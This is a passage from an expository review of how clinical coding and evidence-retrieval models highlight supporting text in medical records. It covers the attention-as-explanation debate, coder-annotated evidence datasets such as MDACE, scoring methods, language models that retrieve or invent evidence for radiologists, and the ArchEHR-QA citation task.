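| 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 (as learned) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 (reversed) | 0.46 | 0.90 |

In the second version, the diabetes code gets a probability of 0.90 even if most of the attention weight is on "reduced ejection fraction". A doctor who sees "history of diabetes" highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model needed that position to predict the code.

CAML is closer to the first version, because each of its vectors depends on only ten words. Jain and Wallace draw firm conclusions only about recurrent networks, and suggest that convolutional networks may behave better if designed carefully. Their results therefore raise doubts about CAML's highlights but don't refute them.

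Jain and Wallace found an exception when the model predicted diabetes. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and they had difficulty finding very different weights that gave the same result. They think this is because a few words indicate diabetes almost with certainty. A coding system needs to show snippets only for the codes it assigns, so the diabetes highlights a coder would see are the ones that passed these tests. Jain and Wallace stress that this was an exception, and a diagnosis without such clear words may not behave the same way.

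### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the second premise. (Wiegreffe had also worked on CAML.) They object that Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, whereas a model computes them with a component trained together with the rest of the model. Nobody had shown that a trained model would ever produce the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had also searched for new weights separately for each text, with hundreds or thousands of weights to adjust and only one probability to keep constant, so it is unsurprising that they found some.

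Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a prediction can have more than one explanation. A discharge summary may list diabetes under the patient's history and metformin under the medications, and either would justify the code. A highlight on the history isn't wrong just because the metformin would have been enough. Jain and Wallace had considered this case and said the model should then highlight all the explanations. That would be useful to someone auditing the model, but a coder who has to justify one code may need only one explanation.

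Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four experiments of their own on recurrent networks. In the first, they gave every word the same weight. The F1 for diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.706 and the F1 for anaemia from 0.938 to 0.899, whereas on one set of news articles it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model does equally well without its learned attention weights, they can hardly explain its predictions, and a doctor can ignore its highlights. On the two medical tasks, the learned weights improve the F1, but the model achieves most of its score without them.

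In the second experiment, they trained the same network eight more times from different random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary between training runs. The weights varied widely in summaries of patients without diabetes. A hospital that retrained its model might therefore see the highlights in these summaries move even though nothing about the patients had changed. This variation makes the different weights that Jain and Wallace found for such summaries less surprising, but it is also a reason to trust the highlights less.

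The third experiment tested whether the weights are useful outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple network that reads each word without its neighbours and imposed different sets of weights on it. The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth experiment.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes, F1 | Anaemia, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
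| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For diabetes, the simple network did better with the recurrent network's weights than with those it had learned itself. The heavily weighted words must therefore be informative about the diagnosis even out of context, which supports using the highlights to help doctors find relevant text. The adversarial weights were far less useful for diabetes but just as good for anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this difference partly to the anaemia weights staying closer to the originals.

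The fourth experiment met their own objection that the substitute weights did not come from a trained model. They trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while putting its attention elsewhere, with the cost

cost = difference in prediction − λ · KL(new weights, original weights)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and a larger λ rewards greater distance from the original weights. To report the result they used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words.

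For diabetes, the second network reached a divergence of 0.41 with the same F1 as the first, 0.775. Moving about 59% of the attention weight to words that the first network ignored would produce the same divergence. A network trained only to imitate the predictions, with no reward for diverging, reached 0.10. Pushing the divergence up to 0.65 lowered the F1 to 0.690. For anaemia, the divergence reached 0.48 with no loss of accuracy.

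A hospital could thus have two equally accurate diabetes models whose highlights often differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that such alternatives exist and should make anyone looking for the one faithful explanation cautious, but they maintain that the result doesn't invalidate highlights meant only to be plausible. This seems right for a coder checking a single code. For anyone who wants to know how the model works, the fourth experiment supports Jain and Wallace's argument more than it rebuts it.

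*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and cites later work which found that the value of attention as an explanation depends heavily on the task. The difference between summaries with and without diabetes suggests that its value can also depend on the answer. Jain and Pinter, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute, later worked together on the select-then-predict method FRESH.

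### Lay readers and professional coders

Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that judging plausibility requires human readers, and that Jain and Wallace had not consulted any. Kim, Deng and colleagues asked eight people to rate snippets for 3,813 predicted codes in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes to Support Humans* (2022). CAML's test had covered 100. Six of the raters were certified professional coders, and two had no experience of medical coding.

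The snippets came from two versions of the xRAC system. One version takes them from the attention weights of a transformer, a newer type of network in which every position can draw on the whole text. It is more accurate than CAML, with a micro-F1 of 0.588 on the full set of MIMIC-III codes. The other version trains a simple linear model for each code to imitate the transformer's probabilities. This gives every word a fixed weight that anyone can inspect, but lowers the micro-F1 to 0.460. Both versions show the four-word sequence with the highest average weight, plus five words on either side, as in CAML's test.

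The raters saw both snippets for each code in random order, without knowing which version had produced which. They rated each snippet highly informative, informative or irrelevant. The table gives the share they rated informative or highly informative.

| Source of the snippet | Lay raters | Professional coders |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Linear models | 57.3% | 9.4% |

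The professional coders were much stricter, especially with the linear models. A lay test would have suggested that more than half of the linear models' snippets were usable, but the coders rejected nine out of ten. This is surprising because logistic regression, another linear method, did almost as well as attention in CAML's test. Kim and colleagues don't explain the contrast, but it shows the risk of having people who don't know the field evaluate medical highlights.

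One of their sample questions, about the code for dental caries (tooth decay), suggests what a coder might object to. In one snippet the four highest-weighted words are "and right heart catheterization", and in the other they refer to exploratory surgery of the abdomen. Both snippets mention dental extractions, but only among the surrounding words that the system adds for context. A lay reader may accept the snippets as support for the code because extractions involve teeth, but a coder may want to know why the dentist removed the teeth, since decay is not the only possible reason.

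The two groups also disagreed about which snippets were highly informative. Both groups gave that rating to only 39.2% of the attention snippets that at least one group had rated highly informative. Based on each group's totals, that is about 830 snippets, or half of the 1,652 that the lay raters had rated highly informative.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the system still requires professional coders, even though they describe its predictions as more accurate than those of human coders. *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (Kim, 2022) summarises the earlier comparison behind the accuracy claim. Two certified coders coded a sample of MIMIC-III notes, and by one measure of overlap, the transformer's codes matched the hospital's 3.9 times as well as theirs did. But the transformer was trained on tens of thousands of summaries coded at the same hospital, so part of its lead may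 come from having learned the hospital's coding habits rather than from better coding.

The ratings support keeping professional coders, although nobody in the study assigned codes using the snippets. Lay raters accepted many snippets that coders considered irrelevant, so they would probably also approve codes that the record doesn't support. The coders themselves found 1,436 of the 3,813 attention snippets irrelevant, and for those codes they would have to search the notes. Kim and colleagues add that coders sometimes have to combine information from separate parts of a record, which a single 14-word snippet can't show them.

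## Billing codes with evidence marked by professional coders

In the tests of CAML and xRAC, people rated every snippet by hand, so a new model would need new ratings. If coders mark the evidence in a set of records once, a program can score any later model against their marks. *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first public dataset of this kind for billing codes.

Two teams of two professional coders marked evidence in admissions from MIMIC-III for two months. The first team, which specialised in inpatient billing, marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough to justify each code. Coders normally work this way, because once they can justify a code, they ignore equally good evidence later in the record. The second team specialised in billing for doctors' professional fees and marked complete evidence, meaning every passage that supports a code. This takes much longer,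 so the team finished only 52 of the 302 admissions.

| | Sufficient evidence | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 302 | 52 |
| Evidence spans | 3,936 | 5,563 |
| Codes per admission | 11 | 31 |
| Spans per admission | 13 | 107 |
| Spans per code | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Average length in words | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Beckh and colleagues compared the two teams' evidence in the 118 notes that both had marked. The teams had 331 codes in common, and the sufficient evidence was a subset of the complete evidence for only 55 of them, or one in six, though one would expect this for every code. (Beckh and colleagues looked for a "strict" subset, which, taken literally, would exclude codes where both teams marked exactly the same words.) The teams follow different billing rules, and Cheng and colleagues concede that the second team may have missed some evidence in admissions with many notes.

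Coders on the same team also disagreed. When both members of a team marked the same three charts, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 for sufficient evidence and 0.24 for complete evidence, partly because they marked the same fact in different places. After they discussed their differences and a supervisor settled any that remained, agreement rose to 0.97 and 0.96.

A model said to have found "the" evidence for a code has therefore found only a passage that one coder marked. An unmarked passage may support the code just as well, as on Evidence Inference. Scoring models against the first mention of a diagnosis wouldn't solve this, because Beckh and colleagues found that sufficient evidence did not come earlier in the documents than complete evidence.

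### Scoring a two-word highlight

Suppose the coder marked "hypertension" and the model highlights "severe hypertension". Half of the highlighted words are in the mark, so precision is 0.5. The highlight covers the whole mark, so recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. The score is mediocre even though the highlight gives the reader everything she needs to check the code. With a ten-word mark, one extra word would still leave an F1 of 0.95. MDACE's marks are so short that small differences in where a highlight starts or ends change the score a lot.

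Cheng and colleagues also calculate scores that ignore position, so a highlight counts as correct if the same words are marked anywhere in the text. Beckh and colleagues instead sort highlights into five types. An exact match contains the same words as the marks. A proximate match touches every marked passage and stays within ten tokens of the marks (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). A partial match misses a marked passage or extends further from the marks. The other two types are "no match" and "empty", which means the model highlights nothing for a code.

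The table shows these measures for an invented summary that mentions "severe hypertension" on admission, "HTN" in the medical history and "hypertension" in the final diagnosis. The coder marked only the word "hypertension" in the first mention.

| Model's highlight | F1 | F1 ignoring position | Type of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hypertension" on admission | 1.00 | 1.00 | Exact |
| "severe hypertension" on admission | 0.67 | 0.67 | Proximate |
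| "hypertension" on admission and in the final diagnosis | 0.67 | 1.00 | Partial |
| "hypertension" in the final diagnosis | 0 | 1.00 | None |
| "HTN" in the medical history | 0 | 0 | None |

All five highlights would let a coder check the code. Ignoring position gives credit to one of the two that scored zero, but it can also give credit for matching text that means something else. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "hr", which can stand for "hour" or "heart rate". For the best of their own models, ignoring position raised F1 from 43.0% to 56.8%.

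### Training with the coders' marks, and without them

Like CAML, that model gives each code its own attention weights, but Cheng and colleagues trained it with an added penalty for weights that differ from the coders' marks. Using 181 marked discharge summaries in this way raised the F1 of the highlights from 36.2% to 43.0%, while coding accuracy stayed about the same. The model was much better at finding single words than phrases. In a sample of 50 highlights, it got 30 of 33 one-word spans exactly right but only 3 of 17 longer ones, often because it stopped too early, as when it highlighted only "peptic" in "peptic ulcer disease".

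Marks like these are expensive, and every new version of the code system needs its own. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024) tried to get highlights as good as those from models trained on such marks, but without using the marks for training. They used a version of PLM-ICD, a transformer that was among the most accurate coding models of the time.

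Their first idea was to train the model to rely less on irrelevant words, in the hope that such words would then also disappear from the highlights. They tried three methods:

- Gradient regularisation adds a penalty when small changes to the words' vectors have a large effect on the model's error.
- Projected gradient descent adds a little noise to the vectors, chosen to do as much harm as possible, and trains the model to predict correctly anyway.
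- Token masking hides about 90% of the text and trains the model to give the same answer from the rest.

Their second idea was a new way of scoring words. Tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation marks, made up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. They still often got high attention weights. Edin and colleagues suspect that the transformer stores information about the surrounding text at these positions, so a comma after "endocarditis" could hold information about the diagnosis.

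Their score, AttInGrad, multiplies the attention weight by a second measure of importance:

score = a · ‖x ⊙ ∂f/∂x‖

Here a is the attention weight of a token, x is its vector before the transformer mixes in the context, and f is the model's output for the code. The derivative measures how strongly f responds to small changes in x. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number, and the bars give the length of the resulting vector. In this example, with invented numbers, the code is for endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining:

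| Token | Attention weight | Gradient-based score | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| "endocarditis" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| The comma after it | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| "asthma" | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.008 |

Attention alone would rank the comma first, and the gradient-based score alone would rank "asthma" almost as high as "endocarditis". The product of the two scores is high only for tokens with reasonably high values on both.

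Edin and colleagues trained each version of the model from ten random starting points and compared its highlights with the sufficient evidence in 61 test summaries. The table gives the average F1 of the highlights in percent.

| Training | Attention | Gradient-based score | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 31.6 | 41.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 37.7 | 33.0 | 41.2 |
| Token masking | 37.0 | 33.1 | 41.9 |
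| Projected gradient descent | 35.4 | 31.4 | 39.3 |
| With the coders' marks | 42.2 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

Token masking with AttInGrad reached 41.9%, almost the same as the 42.2% of the earlier method, which used attention weights trained on the marks. Coding accuracy was similar for all five training methods, with micro-F1 between 67.5% and 68.1%.

Almost all of the improvement came from AttInGrad, since the ordinary model already reached 41.5% with it. Token masking added 0.4 points, far less than the standard deviation between training runs, which was more than three points. AttInGrad also reduced the share of codes without any highlight, from 21.1% to 3.0% for the ordinary model.

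Training on the marks adds only 1.5 points for a hospital that already uses AttInGrad. It hardly improved the gradient-based score, so Edin and colleagues suspect that it mainly repairs the attention weights and doesn't teach the model to use better evidence. The faithfulness tests support this. When they hid the words with low attention weights, the ordinary model lost 29% of its confidence on average, and the model trained on marks lost 42%. The trained model's highlights agreed better with the coders but seem to have left out more of what the model used. With token masking and AttInGrad, the loss was 18%.

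The method still needs some marked evidence to set the score above which a word is highlighted. Edin and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on 60 other summaries that coders had marked.

### Reading the misses

A model with an F1 of about 42% can still highlight some of the right text in most cases. Beckh and colleagues looked more closely at two of these models, the best one trained on marks and the best one trained without them, both with AttInGrad. The one trained on marks did better, highlighting at least one correct token in about 80% of the 586 test cases, but exact matches were few.

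The models split words into pieces called tokens, and highlighting one correct token may not help much. A highlight can consist of only "pirin" from "aspirin", so Beckh and colleagues recommend always showing the whole word. Capital letters caused more trouble. "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" was split into nine pieces, and neither model found the relevant ones.

Two authors then read the highlights that didn't overlap with the marks at all. They judged that 46% of these from the model trained on marks, and 53% from the other model, meant the same as what the coder had marked. By their judgment, the better model failed completely in only about one case in ten. But they had only basic medical knowledge and compared the words without their context, so they would have accepted "hypertension" even if it came from a sentence about the patient's mother.

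One model highlighted the antiviral drug "acyclovir" along with "shingles", and researchers differ on how far a drug counts as evidence of a diagnosis. Beckh and colleagues accept a drug that the patient took before the stay as a sign of disease, though not as the main explanation. They give no weight to a drug that doctors prescribed after making the diagnosis. Li and colleagues are less strict and count drugs as valid evidence. A drug can help point a coder to the diagnosis, but she would still need to find the diagnosis itself.

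Beckh and colleagues also found that the fewer words a model highlighted for a code the coders had assigned, the more often it failed to predict that code. One likely explanation is that a model that finds little support for a code gives it a low probability and has little to highlight. Coders can't use sparse highlights as a warning sign for these missed codes, because they never see highlights for codes the model doesn't suggest.

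The test has a more serious gap for her purposes. It includes codes the model missed (212 of the 586 for the model trained on marks) but leaves out codes it wrongly suggested, since the coders marked no evidence for them. The scores therefore don't show how convincing the highlights for wrong codes look. Beckh and colleagues ask researchers to at least report how many wrong codes the model suggested.

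### New marks for the hospital's own codes

MDACE's first team could consult the hospital's original codes but coded each chart from scratch. They confirmed only 45% of the 5,250 codes the hospital had assigned, partly because more than a third of the admissions had no operative notes, which coders need to code procedures. Li and colleagues object that the mismatch makes models trained on the hospital's codes look worse than they are. PLM-ICD's precision among its top eight codes falls from 78.0% on the usual MIMIC-III test to 55.3% on MDACE.

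A dataset published in August 2025 contains 150 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and keeps the hospital's ICD-10 codes. An annotator with a medical degree marked everything that supported each code, from single words to whole sentences. The annotator marked an average of 36 passages per summary, or 2.4 per code, with an average length of 5.4 tokens.

The dataset has marked evidence for 2,223 of the 2,422 codes assigned to these summaries. Li and colleagues attribute the missing evidence mostly to mistakes by the hospital's coders. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) attributes it to the coders' use of the full chart, including documents that MIMIC-IV does not contain. Readers can't tell from the summaries alone which explanation is right for a given code. Either way, a model trained to predict one of these codes has to learn from text that doesn't support it.

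A second annotator marked the evidence for some of the codes in 13 of the summaries. The two annotators' marks agreed with an F1 of 53% for tokens and 32% for exact passages. These figures are a fairer comparison for a model's scores on this dataset than 100%.

Li and colleagues first tested faithfulness, using CAML, PLM-ICD and LAAT, which is similar to CAML but uses a recurrent network. Limiting PLM-ICD to the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights, 11% to 16% of the text, reduced its precision by 10% on the 50 most common codes and by 25% on the full set. Removing the highest-weighted tokens generally reduced LAAT's performance most. PLM-ICD's performance fell less, which the researchers attribute to its ability to find relevant information in the remaining text.

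In the plausibility tests, the researchers also asked language models to copy out the passages that support a given code, and tried a simple method that links medical terms to codes. The table gives token-level F1 scores against the annotator's marks.

| Source of the evidence | F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.8% |
| Linked medical terms | 6.3% |
| LAAT, 200 tokens | 5.0% |
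| PLM-ICD, 200 tokens | 4.3% |
| CAML, 200 tokens | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that attention-based highlights do not match human explanations, but much of the gap comes from the length of the highlights. The annotator marked only about 13 tokens per code, so a model that highlighted 200 tokens, including all 13, would have a precision below 7% and an F1 of about 12%. Edin and colleagues' results on MDACE show that attention performs much better with a suitable cut-off.

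The language models also had an easier task, because they were given the correct code and only had to find the evidence, while the coding models had to predict the code too. Gemini's passages are search results rather than explanations of a prediction, so faithfulness doesn't apply to them, but search results may be all a coder needs.

Adding examples from five marked summaries to the instructions improved Gemini's results considerably. For high blood pressure, F1 rose from 27.0% to 53.8%, and for atrial fibrillation from 28.0% to 47.9%, though only 11 summaries remained to test the latter. Gemini could learn from these examples what this annotator tends to mark, though it probably did not learn any medicine. Some of the marks are questionable, such as aspirin and clopidogrel for the code for long-term use of anticoagulants. Both drugs act on platelets and have separate codes in the American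 version of ICD-10.

### A language model as the annotator

Li and colleagues paid their annotators £10 per summary. At that rate, marking the 122,000 MIMIC-IV summaries that they ran Gemini on would cost over £1.2 million. If a coding model could learn from Gemini's marks, a hospital would need people only to check a sample.

They first used these marks as Cheng and colleagues had used the coders' marks, with an added penalty on PLM-ICD's attention weights. They trained on about 83,000 marked summaries and the 50 most common codes. Coding accuracy stayed almost the same, with a micro-F1 of 73.3% compared with 73.4%, and the F1 for evidence rose only from 9.5% to 10.6%.

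Their other approach treats coding as named entity recognition, the task of finding and labelling items such as names in a text. The model labels each supporting passage with its code, so it produces codes and evidence together. They trained it on 5,000 summaries that Gemini had annotated.

| Model | Coding, micro-F1 | Coding, macro-F1 | Evidence, F1 for tokens | Evidence, F1 for exact passages |
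|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD, 50 tokens | 68.2% | 61.1% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
| Entity recognition | 67.8% | 53.5% | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | – | – | 29.4% | 18.2% |

The entity model matched more passages exactly than Gemini, its teacher model, but scored lower on individual tokens. Li and colleagues think the entity model learned consistent patterns from thousands of examples, while Gemini sometimes overlooks a passage.

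Coding accuracy fell slightly by micro-F1 and more by macro-F1, so the loss mainly affects the less common of the 50 codes. Recall rose from 68.8% to 76.3%, but precision fell from 67.6% to 60.9%, so about four in ten suggested codes did not match the hospital's own coding. A coder would have to reject more suggestions, each with a highlighted passage that appears to support it.

### Language models that choose the codes as well

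Newer systems leave the choice of codes to the language model too. *Code Like Humans* (2025) divides the work among several language-model agents, and *KREL* (2026) has a language model reason over clinical evidence using medical knowledge. Both use MDACE for testing. *Code Like Humans* cites the dataset's agreement of 0.97 as a strength, but the coders reached that figure only after discussing their differences. A system that works alone is more comparable to a coder before the discussion, when agreement was 0.53.

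The list of codes a system may choose from also matters. *KREL* uses two settings, one limited to the codes in the benchmark and one with the complete American ICD-10 list of over 70,000 diagnosis codes. The larger part of MDACE contains only 1,024 different codes. A score from the first setting therefore doesn't measure how well a system would do in a hospital, where nobody can rule out the other codes in advance.

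To test the complete list of codes, *KREL* also uses 500 random MIMIC-IV summaries, with the hospital's codes as the answer key. If about 8% of those codes have no support in the text, as in Li and colleagues' sample, a system that suggests only codes it can support with a quotation will miss them and may score lower than one that guesses. *From Documents to Spans* describes a similar problem in training, where the hospital's codes are unreliable and MDACE is too small to replace them. It proposes training language models on short evidence spans, so that they learn which words support a code without also learning one hospital's coding habits.

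## Language models that search the chart for evidence, judged by radiologists

A billing coder works through the record after the patient has gone home. A radiologist in an emergency department may suspect a haemorrhage on a brain scan and know that dozens of earlier notes could help, but have no time to open them. Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs*, tested whether a language model could read those notes for her. (An EHR is an electronic health record.)

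The radiologist names a diagnosis she is considering, and the model searches the chart for evidence that the patient has the condition or is at risk of it. For example, taking blood thinners after recent surgery at the back of the skull puts a patient at risk of a brain haemorrhage, while a report of fresh bleeding there is a sign of one.

### A yes or no before the reasons

The program splits the notes into pieces of up to 750 tokens, including the instructions. For each piece, it asks the model whether the patient is at risk of the diagnosis and, separately, whether the patient has it. It asks for the reasons or signs only if the answer is yes.

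Asking in this order makes a large difference. Ahsan and colleagues paired 40 notes with conditions the patients did not have. When a single instruction asked for both an answer and an explanation, Flan-T5 answered "no" for 7.5% of the notes and Mistral-Instruct for about 28%. When the program asked for the yes or no separately, both models answered "no" for all 40. Adding worked examples to the instruction made the results worse. For a patient with a feeding tube, one model's explanation for a risk of encephalitis (inflammation of the brain) was that the tube could be pulled out of the body and into the brain.

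The two models, with 11 billion and 7 billion parameters, were small enough to run inside the hospital, as its privacy rules required. Both are far weaker than current models, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers compared these language models with an older kind of search. GPT-3.5 listed risk factors for the diagnosis, and ClinicalBERT, a small language model trained on clinical notes, turned that list into a vector. The program then returned the 20 sentences in the patient's notes whose vectors were most similar to it. Because this system copies sentences from the notes, it can't invent evidence.

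### Sixteen cases and three radiologists

The cases came from MIMIC-III and from the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. All the patients had a brain scan within 48 hours of arriving and at least ten notes on file. One radiologist listed the diagnoses discussed in the scan reports of ten patients from each source. The researchers drew 16 pairs of a patient and a diagnosis from these lists, eight from each source, with 332 notes. To save time, they left out diagnoses with more than 20 pieces of evidence, so the test excludes the cases in which a radiologist would have the most evidence to read.

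Three radiologists with 8, 15 and 25 years of experience judged every piece of evidence. They imagined reading a scan in the emergency department and being worried about the diagnosis. They first checked whether the evidence was in the note, then rated how relevant it was. On ten pieces that all three rated, their average agreement was 0.68 (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

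The last column of the table comes from a separate test on 20 Brigham patients. Radiologists marked 200 notes that contained evidence for a diagnosis the patient received within the following year, and the researchers counted how many of these notes each system recognised.

| System | Useful, MIMIC-III | Useful, Brigham | Invented | Relevant notes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | 47.7% | 59.0% | 4.9% | 58.2% |
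| Flan-T5 | 41.5% | 48.4% | 9.4% | 70.0% |
| Sentence search | 34.4% | 39.7% | – | 80.4% |

The ranking by usefulness is the reverse of the ranking by notes found. Mistral-Instruct gave the radiologists the least to discard, but it missed four in ten of the relevant notes, so a radiologist can't assume that it has found all the evidence. Sentence search always returns 20 sentences, however poor the match, which helps it find more notes but also fills its results with irrelevant text.

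Much of the remaining evidence was true but of little use. The radiologists labeled such evidence "weak correlation", a label they used less often for Mistral-Instruct than for the other two systems. One example is a motorcycle accident given as evidence of pneumocephalus, or air inside the skull. Motorcycle accidents can cause head injuries, which can cause pneumocephalus, but a radiologist learns little about this patient's scan from the accident. Ahsan and colleagues remark that such evidence may be epidemiologically correct and still not help with an individual patient.

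### Inventions that fit the diagnosis

Some of the evidence the models invented was what a radiologist would hope to find. For a patient with suspected chemoradiation necrosis (the death of brain tissue after cancer treatment), Mistral-Instruct generated a history of the condition that was not in the record. For a patient with suspected demyelination (loss of the insulating layer around nerve fibres), Flan-T5 listed numbness and tingling in the arms and legs, a typical symptom that was not in the notes.

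The models' confidence helped to detect this invented evidence. A language model assigns a probability to each word it writes, and the researchers combined these into one score for each piece of evidence, adjusted for length. The area under the curve was above 0.9 for both models, so a randomly chosen piece of real evidence would score higher than a randomly chosen invented one more than nine times out of ten.

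Ahsan and colleagues suggest that a system could withhold evidence with a low score. Because most evidence is real, this would withhold some real evidence too. If a model produced 200 pieces of evidence, ten of them invented, a cut-off that removed nine of the ten could easily remove 30 real ones as well. The result is also based on only about two dozen invented pieces, estimated by applying the average rates in the table to the 319 pieces the models produced between them.

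The researchers also had Mistral-Instruct check the evidence by asking it whether, according to the note, the patient had each risk factor. By the counts in their table, this check caught 14 of 18 invented items. They then used the same model to grade the systems on 150 more cases. The language models again did better than sentence search, and Mistral-Instruct had the highest share of useful evidence, although it was grading its own output.

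### A written summary or a copied sentence

The radiologists generally preferred the models' summaries to copied sentences. For one patient, the summary was "The patient has a TBI" (traumatic brain injury), while the search returned several lines of nursing shorthand in capitals with "TBI" in the middle. Clinical notes often lack proper punctuation, so a program that splits them into sentences tends to join the useful words to unrelated ones. A summary can also combine facts. A radiologist rated "Recent fossa surgery and now on anti-coagulants" very useful because the two together make a haemorrhage likely.

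But a summary takes longer to check. To help the radiologists check it, the researchers highlighted sentences in the note that closely resembled the summary. The highlighted sentences were usually right, but the program missed many others, and the radiologists then had to read the entire note. A doctor in an emergency department would have to do the same.

Summaries can also mix good and bad reasons. One attributed a patient's risk of chemoradiation necrosis to her seizures and brain abscess as well as to her chemotherapy and radiation, though only the treatment was relevant.

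In three cases the radiologists preferred the copied sentences. In one of these, a case of suspected demyelination, the search returned lines from a pathology report that pointed to a glioma, a brain tumour that can look similar on a scan. The language models had been asked only for evidence supporting the diagnosis. Prompting them for evidence against it too would be better, because radiologists need that evidence most when the diagnosis they have in mind is wrong.

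A system can give the doctor a summary to read, with a quotation under it to check. A program can test the quotation before the doctor sees it.

### What an exact match can catch

The test has three steps:

1. Normalise the quotation and the note in the same way. Change capitals to small letters, replace line breaks and repeated spaces with a single space, and use one form for all dashes and quotation marks.
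2. Search the note for the exact string.
3. If the string is absent, reject the quotation and the finding that depends on it. If it is present, store its position so that the doctor can see it in place.

Ge and Qiu ran this kind of check on quotations from pathology reports. It takes little compute and needs no second model. The normalisation has to be mild, because deleting all punctuation would turn "?stroke", a common shorthand for a suspected stroke, into "stroke", and 1.5 mg into 15 mg. The quotation also has to be reasonably long, since the single word "haemorrhage" occurs in most reports on head scans, including normal ones.

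Here is an invented record for a patient whose radiologist suspects bleeding inside the skull:

> 3 March, admission. Mother had a brain haemorrhage at 61. Takes warfarin 5 mg daily.
>
> 3 March, CT head. Subdural haematoma ruled out.
>
> 5 March, pharmacy. Warfarin was stopped in January.

A subdural haematoma is a collection of blood between the brain and the skull, and warfarin is a blood thinner. A model might return these four findings:

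| Finding | Quotation | Exact match | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier brain haemorrhage | "had a brain haemorrhage at 61" | Found | This was the patient's mother |
| Subdural haematoma | "Subdural haematoma" | Found | The next words are "ruled out" |
| Takes a blood thinner | "Takes warfarin 5 mg daily" | Found | A later note corrects this |
| Takes apixaban, another blood thinner | "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" | Not found | The model made it up |

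The check rejects only the apixaban. The other three quotations are genuine, so they pass, and each one supports a false finding.

If the whole sentence is displayed, a doctor who sees "Mother" or "ruled out" will reject the finding at once. This doesn't help with the warfarin error, because that sentence is complete, is about the right patient, and matches the model's finding. To find the error, someone has to read the pharmacy note written two days later.

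### Answers that cite numbered sentences

Another way to prevent truncated quotations is to number the record's sentences and have the model give only the numbers. The program then displays the original sentences, so the model can't alter or shorten them. Researchers have tested this in ArchEHR-QA, a public competition run by the US National Library of Medicine. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes its first round.

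The organisers matched questions that patients had posted on health forums to excerpts from MIMIC notes. A system receives the excerpt, the patient's question and a clinician's shorter version of the question. The excerpts average 26 sentences in the test cases. The system must answer in at most 75 words and cite sentences from the excerpt by number. Annotators had labelled each sentence in the excerpt as essential, supplementary or not relevant.

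In one case, a patient asks whether medicine could have cleared the sludge from a bile duct without ERCP, a procedure in which doctors pass a flexible tube through the mouth to reach the duct. Sentences 1, 5, 6 and 7 of the eight-sentence excerpt are essential, and 2 and 8 are supplementary. A sample answer cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8. The strict score counts only essential sentences as correct, while the lenient score also accepts supplementary ones.

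| Score | Correct citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 and 7 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 1, 7 and 8 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 0.60 |

The answer cites sentence 3 for the claim that medication such as Zosyn, an antibiotic, was not enough to clear the sludge. Sentence 3 mentions only pus and a recommendation to continue Zosyn for at least a week. This citation lowers the score because sentence 3 is not relevant to the question. If the answer had cited sentence 7 for the same claim, its strict precision would have risen to two out of three, even though sentence 7 is about removing stones and doesn't mention medication. The score pools all the citations in an answer, so it doesn't measure whether each one supports the claim beside it.

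A sample answer on the ArchEHR-QA task page has a worse error, the backwards claim that a rupture caused the patient's aneurysm. The sentence cited for this claim mentions a ruptured aneurysm. According to the page, answers can also include sentences without citations, but the scoring may ignore them.

Twenty-nine teams took part in 2025. The overall score is the average of the strict F1 and a measure of how closely the answer resembles a reference text. The winning team, LAMAR, had an overall score of 46.9% and a strict F1 of 58.8%. It cited 72.0% of the essential sentences, and 49.6% of its citations were to essential sentences. The organisers' simple baseline, Llama 3.3 70B without examples, cited only 32.8% of the essential sentences, but 65.3% of its citations were to essential sentences. LAMAR used a language model to write artificial examples that showed another model how to select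 evidence.

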